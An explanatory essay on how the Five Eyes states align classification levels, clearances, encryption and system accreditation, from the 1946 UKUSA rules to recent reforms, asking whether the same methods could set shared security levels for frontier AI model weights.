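# Shared security standards among the Five Eyes states, and whether frontier model weights could have common security levels

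## What has to match before a secret can cross a border

The Five Eyes is the intelligence and security partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began in signals intelligence, which is intelligence from electronic communications. In March 1946, the United States and the United Kingdom signed a secret agreement to continue their wartime collaboration. *Five eyes five countries* dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's and New Zealand's to 1956. The partnership has since spread to defence and border security, according to New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). New Zealand is the smallest member, and its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), describes itself as too small to collect intelligence on every threat to the country. It relies on its partners for support, technology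 and intelligence it could not otherwise get.

This kind of sharing puts one state's secrets on another state's computers. The five states have different laws and different systems for marking secrets, so they have to agree in advance how each will protect what the others send. New Zealand publishes enough of its rules to show how such arrangements work.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

A classification level grades information by the harm that disclosure would do. New Zealand has six, from IN CONFIDENCE to TOP SECRET. Cheryl Gwyn, then the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, explains in *A review of the New Zealand Security Classification System* (2018) that information is SECRET if its compromise would damage national interests "in a serious manner", for instance by raising international tension or seriously damaging a valuable intelligence operation. The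 government's wallchart, *New Zealand Government Information Security Classification System* (Protective Security Requirements, 2023), puts SECRET at impact level five of six, "extreme". Each classification level has rules for storing, sending and destroying the material.

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with material up to a given level. In New Zealand, the Security Intelligence Service does the vetting, and its inquiries widen as the level rises. Clearance holders may still read only the material they need for their jobs.

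A releasability marking names the countries whose cleared staff may see the material. New Zealand officials write REL TO ("releasable to") followed by the countries, or NEW ZEALAND EYES ONLY where no other country qualifies. They add the marking to the classification level, so one SECRET document can be open to four partners and another to none.

Product evaluation tests a device or program against a published security standard, separately from any system that uses it. The main international standard is the Common Criteria, which has seven grades of assurance, EAL1 to EAL7, with higher grades requiring more design evidence and testing. The GCSB's *Product Selection and Acquisition* (2025) tells agencies that a certified product might still not meet their needs, because the evaluators examined the wrong functions for the purpose or assumed a different operating environment.

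Accreditation is the decision that a system may operate at a stated classification level. The GCSB's *Understanding and using the NZISM* (2025), the opening of New Zealand's information security manual, distinguishes it from certification, which is a formal assertion that the system meets minimum standards and its agreed design. Accreditation comes afterwards, when a senior official reviews the remaining risk and accepts it on the agency's behalf. Australia has much the same arrangement under another name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026) defines an "authorising officer" as a senior executive who can authorise a system to operate at an acceptable level of risk. So even a network built from evaluated products may not carry SECRET material until an official with the authority approves it.

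### One report from Wellington to Washington

Suppose a GCSB analyst in Wellington wants to share a finished intelligence report with a colleague at an American agency in Washington. The analyst marks it SECRET, REL TO USA. The checks in this example follow New Zealand's published rules.

The American reader has to know what the marking means. Both countries have a SECRET level, but the handling rules may differ, and some levels in one country have no counterpart in another. The five therefore rely on comparison tables, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes. Gwyn describes the principle behind them, which is that the report keeps its New Zealand marking and the Americans handle it as though it carried the corresponding American one. Where no level corresponds exactly, the recipient protects the material at a higher level rather than a lower one.

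The next thing to check is the reader's clearance, which an American agency granted after American inquiries. New Zealand could in theory investigate her itself, but it would then have to investigate every American on the distribution list, so it is more practical to rely on the American finding. Partners also rely on New Zealand's vetting, and can choose which grade they require. Gwyn notes that some supply New Zealand with weapons systems on condition that only people who have passed a particular grade of New Zealand vetting operate them.

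Under New Zealand's rules, a report classified CONFIDENTIAL or above may be sent only over networks that do not face the internet, and only with high-grade encryption. *Classify information*, a page on the government website dns.govt.nz, defines "GCSB-encrypted" as encrypted with a GCSB-approved system, and for overseas networks the term applies whether they are public or private. Encryption makes disclosure less likely, but the GCSB's *Cryptographic Fundamentals* (2025) states that the classification stays the same after encryption and that the keys need the same handling as the text they protect. The sender and recipient also need compatible algorithms and keys. An American officer can use a table to look up how to treat a New Zealand marking, but a machine in Washington still cannot decrypt a message if it lacks the cipher. These requirements are part of communications security, which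 covers protecting messages in transit, managing keys and controlling the equipment.

A New Zealand agency that relies on a product's cryptography must choose a product that has completed an evaluation the GCSB recognises. An American validation of the cryptographic module under the US standard FIPS 140 is not enough by itself, but the GCSB may choose to do less of its own testing if the module has one.

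The equipment must also not leak information. Computers, screens and cables give off radio energy, sound and light, and an eavesdropper with the right receiver can sometimes recover what the machine is processing. Emanations security, often called TEMPEST, limits those signals. How strict the limits must be depends partly on location. The GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025) treats sites outside New Zealand as more vulnerable and requires agencies that deploy classified systems overseas to seek the GCSB's help with a threat assessment. Some equipment inside a secure facility at home needs no TEMPEST test. The laboratory test standard is classified CONFIDENTIAL, so an outsider cannot compare its limits with another country's.

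The remaining check concerns the computer system in Washington. Under the GCSB's *Accreditation Framework* (2025), the New Zealand agency sending the information must ensure that the recipient is authorised to have it and protects it to a degree that fits its classification. The agency can seek assurance that the recipient follows New Zealand's own process, rely on an independent reviewer's report, accredit the recipient's system itself, or ask for the recipient's existing accreditation papers and make its own decision from them. Some of these options require a partner to reveal much more than others. An American agency may be willing to share a summary of its approval but not to let New Zealanders inspect its network.

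Under any of these methods, the New Zealand agency still has to accept the risks of the connection, including the chance that an intruder will use the American network to get into its own. The system at the Wellington end needs accreditation too, and the report's marking affects who may grant it. Agency heads usually accredit their own systems, but the GCSB's Director-General has that authority where high-assurance encryption equipment or material with special markings such as REL TO is involved. When several countries run a system together, they name the accreditation authority in a formal agreement.

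A failure at any of these checks should stop the transfer, but an accreditation authority can temporarily waive a requirement or grant an exception if the remaining risk is tolerable. The GCSB warns that agencies cannot make their own risk decisions about some baseline controls without endangering international systems. An exception that seems sensible to New Zealand may create a risk that the United States never agreed to.

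### Three ways to align standards

States can align their standards by adopting identical rules, agreeing on equivalence tables, or recognizing each other's assessments. The report to Washington needed all three: an equivalence table for its marking, compatible rules for the cipher, and recognition of the reader's clearance and perhaps of the receiving system.

Under identical rules, the partners adopt the same text or technical specification. For example, the Australian glossary and the *Glossary of Terms* (2025) from New Zealand's GCSB both define a "caveat", a special marking on classified material, as a term that covers "codewords, source codewords, releasability indicators and special-handling caveats". Having identical rules matters more for encryption, because two cipher machines either work together or do not. But a state that adopts them gives up the freedom to change its rules alone.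 If it finds a weakness or wants a cheaper method, it has to persuade the others to change too, or lose the ability to connect with their systems. Even with identical text, two governments can enforce the same requirement with very different rigor.

An equivalence table is an agreed list that matches one country's classification levels to another's for handling shared material. Each state can still define SECRET as it likes, but it gives up its discretion over material it receives from a partner. The obligations can be broad, as in the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes the text, which the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit brought with a Yale Law School clinic. Each government promised to give the other's classified information at least as much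 protection as the sender did. Neither could use it for any purpose other than the one it was supplied for, or disclose it to a third government without consent.

Privacy International reports that governments have applied that last promise to their own oversight bodies, treating them as third parties, so a watchdog that wants to see shared intelligence may first need a foreign agency's permission. It says this seriously weakens oversight and proposes explicitly exempting oversight bodies. But the restriction can also protect people, because it helps the originating state keep information from a third agency that might misuse it.

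Mutual recognition means accepting a partner's test or approval without repeating it. It saves the most work but requires the most trust, because the accepting state does no check of its own and inherits any mistakes the partner's testers make. States therefore tend to limit what they will recognise. The GCSB describes acceptance of foreign evaluations up to EAL2, near the bottom of the scale, under the international recognition arrangement for the Common Criteria. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) itself evaluates products that protect SECRET and TOP SECRET data, through a separate high-assurance programme. This pattern is what one would expect if governments trust each other's laboratories with ordinary products and become more careful as the possible damage grows.

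A state may decline to share some information by any of these methods. The GCSB's rules require systems that hold NEW ZEALAND EYES ONLY material to remain under the control of a New Zealand national working for the government at all times, however good a partner's security may be.

### Model weights, and the question they raise

An AI model such as those behind commercial chatbots consists largely of numbers, often many billions of them. Training is the long, expensive computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips and software can run the model without involving its developer or paying for the training.

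A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The developer still has its own files, so it may not notice the theft, and the thief can make further copies in other countries. The owner of a lost encryption key can replace it and protect later messages with the new one, but replacing a stolen model with a better one leaves the stolen copy working as well as before. The copy loses some of its value as newer models overtake it, much as an intelligence report goes out of date, but until then its holder has a working tool rather than just information.

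Access to a model differs from possession of its weights. Most users have only access. They send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive answers, but the weights never leave those computers. The developer can keep records, refuse requests, and close accounts it finds dangerous. Someone who possesses the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and, with further training, remove many of its built-in safeguards. A government could therefore let an ally's officials use a model every day and still have good reason to refuse them the weights.

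Sometimes, though, an ally will want the model's weights. An agency that works on SECRET material may need the model on its own isolated network, cut off from the developer's servers, and a laboratory may want to run its model in a data centre in another allied country. The report from Wellington was covered by arrangements built up over eighty years, but these do not automatically cover weights held by a company. New Zealand's classification rules, for example, apply to official information, which Gwyn defines as information held by the government and its agencies.

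Common security levels for weights held by allied laboratories and agencies, if they are possible, could rest on identical rules, an equivalence table, or recognition of each other's inspections. Agreeing on them is difficult partly because "level" can mean two things. A classification level such as SECRET grades information by the harm its disclosure would do. The best-known proposal for weights, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels, SL1 to SL5, that grade protection by the strongest attacker it is meant to stop. Two governments could therefore agree on how much damage the theft of a model would cause and still disagree about which countries' spies its protection must stop.

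## Common rules for signals intelligence, 1943 to 1961

The five states came closest to identical rules in signals intelligence, where the partnership began. A government that discovers someone is reading its messages will change its codes, and every country that was reading them loses the source. A careless officer in London could do as much damage to American intelligence as one in Washington, so the British and American governments each wanted a say in how the other chose and briefed its staff.

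### One set of rules for two countries

On 17 May 1943, the US War Department (1943) made an agreement with Britain's Government Code and Cipher School, the codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park. The agreement matched the two sides' names for the same material, such as Britain's "Y Intelligence" and America's "Special Intelligence B". It also distinguished between intelligence from high-grade enemy codes and intelligence from low-grade ones. To protect secrecy, it called for both countries to use the same methods at every level.

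Its peacetime successor was the secret agreement of 5 March 1946, now called the UKUSA agreement. The date comes from *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a collection of declassified texts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The accompanying *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) sorted material by how the codebreakers had obtained it. Intelligence from deciphered messages was TOP SECRET and had the codeword CREAM. Intelligence from external features of messages, such as call signs and transmitter bearings, was SECRET and had the codeword IVORY. Intercepts that nobody had yet worked on were CONFIDENTIAL. The codeword had to appear on every sheet, including maps, and nobody could use it in front of anyone who was not an authorised reader.

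A reader joined that circle through "indoctrination", a formal briefing on where the intelligence came from. People could receive the material if they needed it for their duties, and most first had to pass special security inquiries. A governing board in each country kept a list of everyone it had briefed, and told the other board which departments received the material and roughly how many briefed people each had. The duty of silence had no time limit and continued even if a newspaper printed the secret. A commander who wanted to attack a target revealed by the intelligence was supposed, where practicable, to send a reconnaissance flight first or arrange some other deception, so that the enemy would attribute the attack to that instead. Encrypted reports had to go over channels reserved for this material and at least as secure as the wartime Combined Cipher Machine.

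Each of the two countries could adapt the scope and wording of its regulations to its own departments, as long as they agreed with the common rules "in every respect". Each also had to send its regulations to the other before issuing them, which gave the other a chance to object.

### Appendix B

By 1953, the rules were in Appendix B and had three categories instead of two. The NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953) appears from its wording to be the edition for exchanges between the United States and Canada. The NSA has also released the British edition, whose opening is nearly identical.

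Category III covered most deciphered messages and other material whose protection came before everything else. It was classified TOP SECRET and had a codeword. Category II covered material on which the partners could accept more risk, such as the solution of weaker codes. It was classified SECRET and also had a codeword. Category I covered low-level material that had to reach many people to be useful, such as plain-language messages between front-line units. It was usually classified CONFIDENTIAL and had no codeword.

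Officials placed a foreign code system in a category by weighing its intelligence value, the difficulty of breaking it and the cryptographic skill of the country that used it. They also compared the benefit of having more readers with the harm of losing the source, and had to consider that a downgrade was hard to undo. The partners kept joint lists of the systems in each category.

Appendix B set minimum standards, which either country could exceed. Everyone who handled the material needed "unquestioned loyalty", without exception. Candidates also had to be citizens of the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom and have no close relatives living in a hostile country, but officials could waive these conditions in a case of compelling need.

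The rules restricted people's later duties according to what they knew. Someone with current knowledge of Category II had to wait six months before taking duties that risked capture, such as flights over enemy territory. For Category III, the wait was at least a year. People who knew precisely how the most sensitive codebreaking worked could not take such duties unless their country's board approved.

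The rules were also stricter for more exposed sites. A listening post that staff probably could not evacuate in time was not allowed to hold Category III documents, and its smallest shift had to be able to destroy everything else before the enemy arrived.

Each country had to tell the other about a breach unless it had good reason to believe that the secret had not reached foreign nationals and would not reach them. The country that had suffered the breach therefore decided whether the other would hear of it. The duty to exchange regulations had also become weaker since 1946, because the 1953 text required each side to forward its regulations "for information" but did not explicitly require it to do so before issuing them.

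Changes to the common rules generally needed both countries' agreement. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) shows that in May 1955 the two boards let the directors of the NSA and of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, amend several appendices, but not Appendix B, between themselves during a general revision. Either side could make some smaller decisions alone. Codewords originally lasted two years unless both boards agreed to replace them sooner, but by October 1956 either board could require a new one. Under the 1953 text, either partner could also move a code system into Category II if both had already listed it as suitable, and the other then had to do the same.

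The partners kept revising the rules. The NSA lists three annexes from January 1959 and a new edition of Appendix B from that July. The annexes sort related information into types that needed the same protection as signals intelligence, types that had to stay in signals intelligence channels, and types that ordinary security rules could cover.

### Three countries that had not signed

Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the UKUSA agreement, but the signatories did not treat them as outsiders, and Appendix J set out their position. *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a memorandum of the American governing board, USCIB, records that the board's executive committee backed a revised version of the appendix on 26 May 1955.

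Under that appendix, which is in the NSA's collection of texts from 1955 and 1956, Britain acted as the intermediary. It had obtained formal assurances from the signals intelligence authorities of all three countries that they would follow the agreement's terms on security, dealings with other states and commercial use. The authorities also had to accept without reservation a set of handling regulations called IRSIG, and Britain would continue to cooperate only while they followed those regulations.

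Canada, Australia and New Zealand accepted the same obligations as the signatories but received less in return. The United States and Britain exchanged nearly everything by default. The other three received only the technical material that the director of the NSA or GCHQ considered relevant to their work, unless the two signatories agreed otherwise. Neither signatory would normally pass them the other's intelligence without the other's consent.

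An annexure dealt with Australia and New Zealand. Their signals intelligence centre, the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne, came under Australia's Department of Defence, but GCHQ controlled its technical work. Its staff were British, Australian and New Zealand. Canada had a purely national centre. The British staff in Melbourne probably made the common rules easier to enforce. The NSA lists a later edition of the annexure, dated 13 February 1961, so Australia and New Zealand still had separate arrangements at the end of the period.

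### The embargo on Australia

Rules for signals intelligence could not protect secrets held elsewhere in a government. Horner's *The ‘fourth arm’ of Australia’s defence*, a chapter based on his official history of Australia's security service, describes how decrypted Soviet telegrams revealed that about a dozen Australians had passed information to the Soviet embassy. The identified suspects included officials of the Department of External Affairs and a typist in the Attorney-General's office.

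The United States tightened its terms for sharing classified information with Australia before it imposed a ban. *Makin to Chifley*, a cable from Australia's ambassador in Washington, reports that in 1947 American officials read Australian representatives the conditions for supplying classified military information and let them take notes, but refused to hand over the document. The National Archives of Australia's *History of Australian intelligence and security* dates British and American unwillingness to continue sharing intelligence to late 1947. The order of events in Horner's account suggests that the United States cut off Australia's access to classified information between February and June 1948.

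Britain also wanted the problem solved. It was developing rockets with Australia, and a file summarised by History Commons, a digital archive, refers to American threats to stop sharing with Britain as well. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of Britain's security service MI5, visited Australia in February 1948 but could not persuade the prime minister, Ben Chifley, to replace the country's existing investigative service. Sillitoe was not yet free to tell Chifley about the decrypted telegrams. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Chifley about them in July, and in August a new decrypt led investigators to the typist.

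Horner writes that Chifley agreed on 20 September to create a service similar to MI5. He then delayed, partly to ask the Americans once more to release information, but they refused. Ministers and MI5 officers settled the plan on 7 February 1949, and on 2 March Chifley told parliament that Justice Geoffrey Reed, a South Australian judge, would lead the new service. Reed later named it the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). It had 94 officers by July 1949 and 141 a year later. The embargo therefore seems to have had most effect in combination with British evidence, which convinced Chifley that the leaks were real. The American refusal then ended his hope of regaining access without a new service.

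Australia presented the reform as a reason to lift the ban. *Sir Frederick Shedden's Appointment with The Secretary* (1949) is the State Department's record of a meeting on 20 April 1949 between the head of Australia's defence department and the US Secretary of State. Shedden said the ban was holding up the training of Australian scientists in Britain and hampering defence planning in the Pacific. He reported MI5's view that Australian safeguards would equal Britain's once the new service was operating. The Secretary asked when that would be, since there might be a delay between appointing a director and having a working organisation. Shedden replied that Reed had begun choosing staff and could build on the work of existing agencies. The Secretary agreed only that it was important to solve the problem.

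It is unclear when the United States lifted the ban. An Australian file held by the National Archives of Australia, *Restoration of flow of classified information to Australia* (1949), covers talks in Washington and London that year, but their result is not clear from the title. The revised Appendix J shows that Australia had regained substantial access to signals intelligence by May 1955. The NSA had liaison officers in Melbourne by then, and the two agencies were to exchange raw intercepts, technical material and finished intelligence. But the NSA decided which Australian tasks qualified, and either agency could withhold material in special circumstances. Australia may have regained access to other kinds of secrets at a different time.

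ASIO was not the only reason Australia regained access. In December 1949, Australians elected a new government under Robert Menzies, which took a harder line on communism than Chifley's had. American officials may have trusted the new ministers as much as the new service. Even so, the embargo shows that a state can push a reluctant partner to build a security institution by withholding secrets. It also shows why shared rules for signals intelligence were not enough, because Australia needed people who could investigate leaks across its government.

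### Why identical rules were possible

The rules covered only signals intelligence, which the partners could lose in much the same way, by alerting the country whose messages they were reading. They could therefore agree in great detail on what to protect, down to lists of individual foreign code systems. Rules for all government secrets would also have had to cover diplomatic reports and weapons designs, which lose their value in different ways.

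Appendix B provides evidence that the small number of readers also mattered. A board could keep a complete list of the people it had briefed for Categories II and III. Category I had to reach many more people, so the partners accepted less uniform rules and let each country distribute it under its normal practice for intelligence of a similar classification. According to the NSA's 1953 text, the signals intelligence authorities would lose some control as a result.

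Governments also owned the material, controlled the careers and postings of many people who handled it, and could keep the rules secret. Britain opened its copy of the agreement to the public only on 25 June 2010, according to the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946). The 1946 regulations banned the supply of signals intelligence to anyone who might use it for commercial gain. Governments could not apply that ban unchanged to model weights, because the companies that hold the weights train models partly to make money.

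The threat of losing intelligence they could not collect alone best explains why Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed rules that the United States and Britain controlled. The United States and Britain could put similar pressure on each other, because the 1956 redraft of their agreement, which officials had approved only informally, allowed either to end it on notice. This pressure works only while the supplier has something its partner cannot easily get elsewhere, and using it can also hurt the supplier. Shedden pointed out in Washington that Australia's rocket range also helped Britain contribute to the Atlantic alliance, so withholding information from Australia weakened a project that served American defence too.

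## Matching classification levels that do not match

Outside signals intelligence, each of the five states has kept its own classification levels. Governments also use these levels for tax plans, police files and other papers that no ally will see, so they have domestic reasons to design them differently and to change them without waiting for the other four. The partners use equivalence tables to match levels across the five systems.

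The British levels below come from the UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (August 2024), and New Zealand's come from the 2023 wallchart by Protective Security Requirements. The entries for the United States and Canada follow Gwyn's 2018 review. Australia's entry also draws on a later study by the New Zealand Government (2020), which records that Australia had removed its CONFIDENTIAL level. Australia, Canada and the United States may have changed their levels since then.

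| Country | Classification levels, highest first | Related markings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TOP SECRET, SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL | FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY, for some unclassified material | Gwyn, 2018 |
| United Kingdom | TOP SECRET, SECRET, OFFICIAL | SENSITIVE, added to OFFICIAL | UK Government, 2024 |
| Canada | TOP SECRET, SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL | PROTECTED C, PROTECTED B, PROTECTED A | Gwyn, 2018 |
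| Australia | TOP SECRET, SECRET, PROTECTED | OFFICIAL-Sensitive, under consideration in 2017 | New Zealand Government, 2020; Gwyn, 2018 |
| New Zealand | TOP SECRET, SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL, RESTRICTED, SENSITIVE, IN CONFIDENCE | UNCLASSIFIED, which is optional | Protective Security Requirements, 2023 |

Only TOP SECRET and SECRET appear in every row. Below them, the same word can mean different things in different countries. PROTECTED is a single level in Australia but part of the name of three markings in Canada. New Zealand's levels are not a simple ranking either. The wallchart puts SENSITIVE and RESTRICTED at the same impact level, three out of six, because SENSITIVE covers policy and privacy while RESTRICTED covers national security.

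### How the comparison tables work

The tables are an appendix to the US intelligence director's register and manual of markings. A recipient that uses them keeps the originator's marking, as with the report to Washington.

That deference depends on an agreement. Under New Zealand's general policy at the time of Gwyn's review, the official who acted on a foreign paper decided its marking, and was not supposed to accept the sender's marking automatically unless the two sides had agreed to this beforehand.

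Gwyn compares New Zealand's levels with each partner's in both directions. The table below shows how New Zealand's four national security levels translate into US and British levels. The last column shows how New Zealand would handle a British paper marked at the British level listed.

| New Zealand marking | American handling | British handling | New Zealand handling of a British paper at that level |
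|---|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| SECRET | SECRET | SECRET | SECRET |
| CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | SECRET | SECRET |
| RESTRICTED | CONFIDENTIAL or FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | RESTRICTED |

Britain has no CONFIDENTIAL level, so it moves New Zealand's CONFIDENTIAL papers up to SECRET. Canada has no RESTRICTED level, so it handles New Zealand's RESTRICTED papers as CONFIDENTIAL. New Zealand also moves incoming material up when it has no matching level, and it treats American papers marked FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY as RESTRICTED.

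A recipient that rounds up to the higher level keeps its promise to protect the material at least as well as the sender does, which rounding down could break. The recipient handles the extra vetting, storage and encryption itself, so the sender has little reason to object unless the higher level keeps the material from someone who needs it.

A recipient with no matching level can also protect a partner's papers at a lower level with added controls. The UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes this method for partners' RESTRICTED papers, which British officials protect as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with some additions. Officials may not discuss these papers in public or over an insecure telephone line. They may send them over an unaccredited system, such as the open internet, only with an approved encryption product or another approved secure mechanism. They may send Britain's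 own OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE papers to a partner without suitable encryption if none is available, local policy allows it and the originator is content, but this exception generally does not apply to partners' RESTRICTED papers.

Even when Britain matches a partner's classification to a higher British level, it does not apply every control of that level. Partners' CONFIDENTIAL papers need the same physical protection as British SECRET, and readers need Security Check clearance, which covers everything up to SECRET. But under the UK Government's minimum requirements for 2020, document registration and protection against leaking signals are generally mandatory only at partner SECRET and above. Below that, they are mandatory only for material from the European Space Agency.

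The tables affect even unclassified material, which receiving states do not automatically treat as public. Britain protects a partner's unclassified papers as OFFICIAL and does not publish them without permission. New Zealand withholds unclassified American information from the public unless the American originator approves its release.

### A paragraph that comes home at a higher level

Suppose a New Zealand agency sends Britain a report marked CONFIDENTIAL. A British analyst quotes one paragraph of it in a new paper and adds comments that would be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE by themselves. The quotation needs SECRET handling in Britain, so the analyst marks the whole paper SECRET. British rules require the prefix "UK" on the copy sent to New Zealand, so that copy is marked UK SECRET. New Zealand handles UK SECRET as its own SECRET, so the quoted paragraph returns one level higher than it left, although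 nobody has judged it more sensitive.

This outcome is an inference from the British rules and Gwyn's tables, not a recorded case. As a partial remedy, the British rules let an official who adds British classified material to a partner's paper consider a dual marking, with one level from each country. A New Zealand reader could then see that the quotation was originally CONFIDENTIAL and ask for a version at that level.

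New Zealand could not lower the marking by itself. Gwyn distinguishes original classification, which applies to new information, from derivative classification, which applies to documents that include already classified information. In New Zealand, a derivative classifier should use the source's level or a higher one, and needs the originator's agreement to change it. Britain originated the new paper, but New Zealand still controls its own report, so the same paragraph could be marked CONFIDENTIAL in one Wellington file and SECRET in another.

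The extra level adds little to New Zealand's storage requirements, because those for CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET are nearly identical. The difficulty is with clearances, because a New Zealander cleared only to CONFIDENTIAL could read the original report but not the British paper that quotes it. To avoid a similar problem, the UK Government warns its officials not to ask a partner's staff for SECRET clearances before they can see their own country's CONFIDENTIAL material.

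Clearances at the higher level also take longer. New Zealand received about 2,500 applications a year for CONFIDENTIAL clearances around the time of Gwyn's review, and each took about an hour to process. She estimated that vetting those applicants to SECRET instead would double the time.

A move from RESTRICTED to CONFIDENTIAL is more disruptive. New Zealand officials can keep RESTRICTED papers on systems that connect to the internet, and can read them without a national security clearance. They can do neither with CONFIDENTIAL papers. Under the GCSB's *NZISM* (2024), the head of an agency generally has authority to approve its systems only up to RESTRICTED. How disruptive it is to round a classification up therefore depends on the levels involved, since one step can move papers from ordinary to isolated networks while another changes little.

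Low-level papers can rise further in classification than in the British example. The United States handles New Zealand's IN CONFIDENCE papers as FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY, and New Zealand handles American papers with that marking as RESTRICTED. If an American document quoted an IN CONFIDENCE paper, New Zealand could therefore end up handling the quoted material as RESTRICTED, two levels above its original marking.

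It is hard to know how often this happens. American agencies reported just under 40,000 original classification decisions in 2015–16 and an estimated 55 million derivative ones. The office that compiles the figures says the derivative estimates are difficult to produce and analyse, and the estimates do not show how many documents quoted a foreign source. With so many derivative decisions, officials probably could not correct every unnecessary rise in classification by asking the originator.

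The 2020 British rules set general minimums for all foreign partners, and Five Eyes material may have special terms. They list eight countries with general security agreements in force, including France, Germany and Japan, but no Five Eyes state. Other arrangements, such as those the Ministry of Defence negotiates for defence information, may cover the partnership.

The current British rules may also differ from those of 2020. The UK Government's *Guidance 1.7* says that officials who hold partners' classified information must follow a separate International Classifications Policy, available from the Government Security Group. The group's August 2025 web page, *Exchanging classified information internationally*, says that the UK National Security Authority, which is part of the group, sets policy on such exchanges.

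### Reforms that one country made alone

Under an equivalence table, each state can still redesign its own classification levels. The partners have often done so, and one state's reform has repeatedly left another without a matching level.

New Zealand had four levels from 1951: TOP SECRET, SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED. The Danks Committee on official information recommended dropping RESTRICTED because it had never related to substantial national security concerns. Officials could put it on almost anything that, "for security reasons", they did not want published. The government was replacing its Official Secrets Act with a law that made official information available unless there was good reason to withhold it, and a catch-all marking did not fit that principle. Cabinet agreed to abolish RESTRICTED in 1982.

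After the reform left no classification below CONFIDENTIAL, New Zealand officials used that level for material that did not need so much protection. According to the Cabinet paper that proposed bringing RESTRICTED back, which Gwyn describes, large volumes of information were going unnecessarily through systems with high-grade encryption, particularly the foreign ministry's overseas cable network. Australia also sent RESTRICTED papers to New Zealand's foreign ministry and defence force, which had to upgrade them to CONFIDENTIAL. Cabinet restored RESTRICTED in December 2000, and added SENSITIVE and IN CONFIDENCE for information that needed protection for reasons other than national security.

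One aim was to match Australia's classifications, but the match did not last. In 2011 Australia cut its seven classifications to four and abolished its own RESTRICTED level. Officials were to mark such material For Official Use Only, which limited its distribution but was not a classification. The old HIGHLY PROTECTED level, for sensitive information outside national security, became part of SECRET.

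A later Australian review found that officials often misunderstood the new distribution markings. In October 2018 the Australian government began another reform, which removed CONFIDENTIAL. Gwyn's tables predate that change and still show an Australian counterpart for New Zealand's CONFIDENTIAL. By the usual principle, Australia would now handle New Zealand's CONFIDENTIAL material as SECRET, as Britain does.

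Britain made the most radical change. In 2014 it replaced its old scheme, which ran from TOP SECRET down to UNCLASSIFIED, with three levels: TOP SECRET, SECRET and OFFICIAL. The government considered the old scheme costly and designed for paper records. The minister in charge complained that security restrictions had made his office computer almost unusable, and that officials could not email RESTRICTED documents outside their department.

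The old levels did not map directly onto the new ones. Material at the top two levels would generally remain at least SECRET, and material up to RESTRICTED would generally become OFFICIAL. A CONFIDENTIAL paper could become either SECRET or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, depending on its contents. Britain generally treats a partner's CONFIDENTIAL papers as SECRET, so it may handle a foreign paper more strictly than a British paper of the same sensitivity.

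British guidance described the step from OFFICIAL to SECRET as a "cliff face", to discourage officials from taking it too readily. Under the old system they could choose CONFIDENTIAL for a borderline case, but the new one has no level in between, so an error in either direction has larger consequences. A paper classified too high goes onto expensive systems that fewer people can reach, and one classified too low has no defences against a foreign intelligence service.

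The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported considerable confusion among departments in 2016, as Gwyn recounts. Some moved OFFICIAL information freely across the internet and used personal email for it, while others sent it only between encrypted departmental accounts. Departments also disagreed about whether OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE was a higher classification or a handling instruction. Officials had estimated annual savings of £110 million to £150 million, but nobody had completed the detailed financial case, so the Cabinet Office could not say how much the reform had saved.

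The auditors' evidence shows that a correct entry in an equivalence table can falsely reassure a partner. In 2016, a New Zealand official could have looked up OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and still not known how a particular British department would treat a paper with that marking. The evidence does not show that three levels are too few, because the auditors also reported that departments were poorly prepared for the change, and better training might have prevented much of the confusion.

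In the United States, the pressure to remove CONFIDENTIAL came partly from a wish to match Britain. In March 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, asked the heads of the intelligence agencies to consider dropping the level from their classification guides. He observed that "few, if any" personnel clearances or network approvals were at that level, and that Britain had eliminated it without ill effect.

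By July 2017 most of the agencies had agreed that they could do without CONFIDENTIAL. The director's office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office had already removed it from their main guides, and the CIA planned to do the same. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted time to study the effect on contractors and on "long-standing information sharing activities". The New Zealand Government wrote in 2020 that the United States was still exploring whether to remove the level and had asked organisations not to use it. Agencies that stop using the level still need to know how to handle CONFIDENTIAL papers they receive.

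### New Zealand's unfinished reform

Gwyn proposed that New Zealand cut its six levels to three, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET, with everything else unclassified. A government review turned her proposal into a four-level system, with a named bottom level for most government information. Officials would have had to reassess existing types of CONFIDENTIAL material and move each up or down. Because its partners' systems had diverged, New Zealand could not match all of them. The government expected the change to bring its levels closer to those of Britain and Australia but further from those of the United States and Canada.

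Officials listed alterations the change would have required to document systems, encryption equipment, supplier contracts and international sharing agreements. Some of these alterations might have had to wait until the agreements came up for renewal. Moving material from CONFIDENTIAL to SECRET could also raise suppliers' costs, which they might pass on to the government. The proposal would have abolished the CONFIDENTIAL clearance but kept the same vetting checks under a new "base" clearance. Gwyn had suggested separating vetting from the classification level in this way, partly because some military jobs need a check even if the information involved does not need a high classification.

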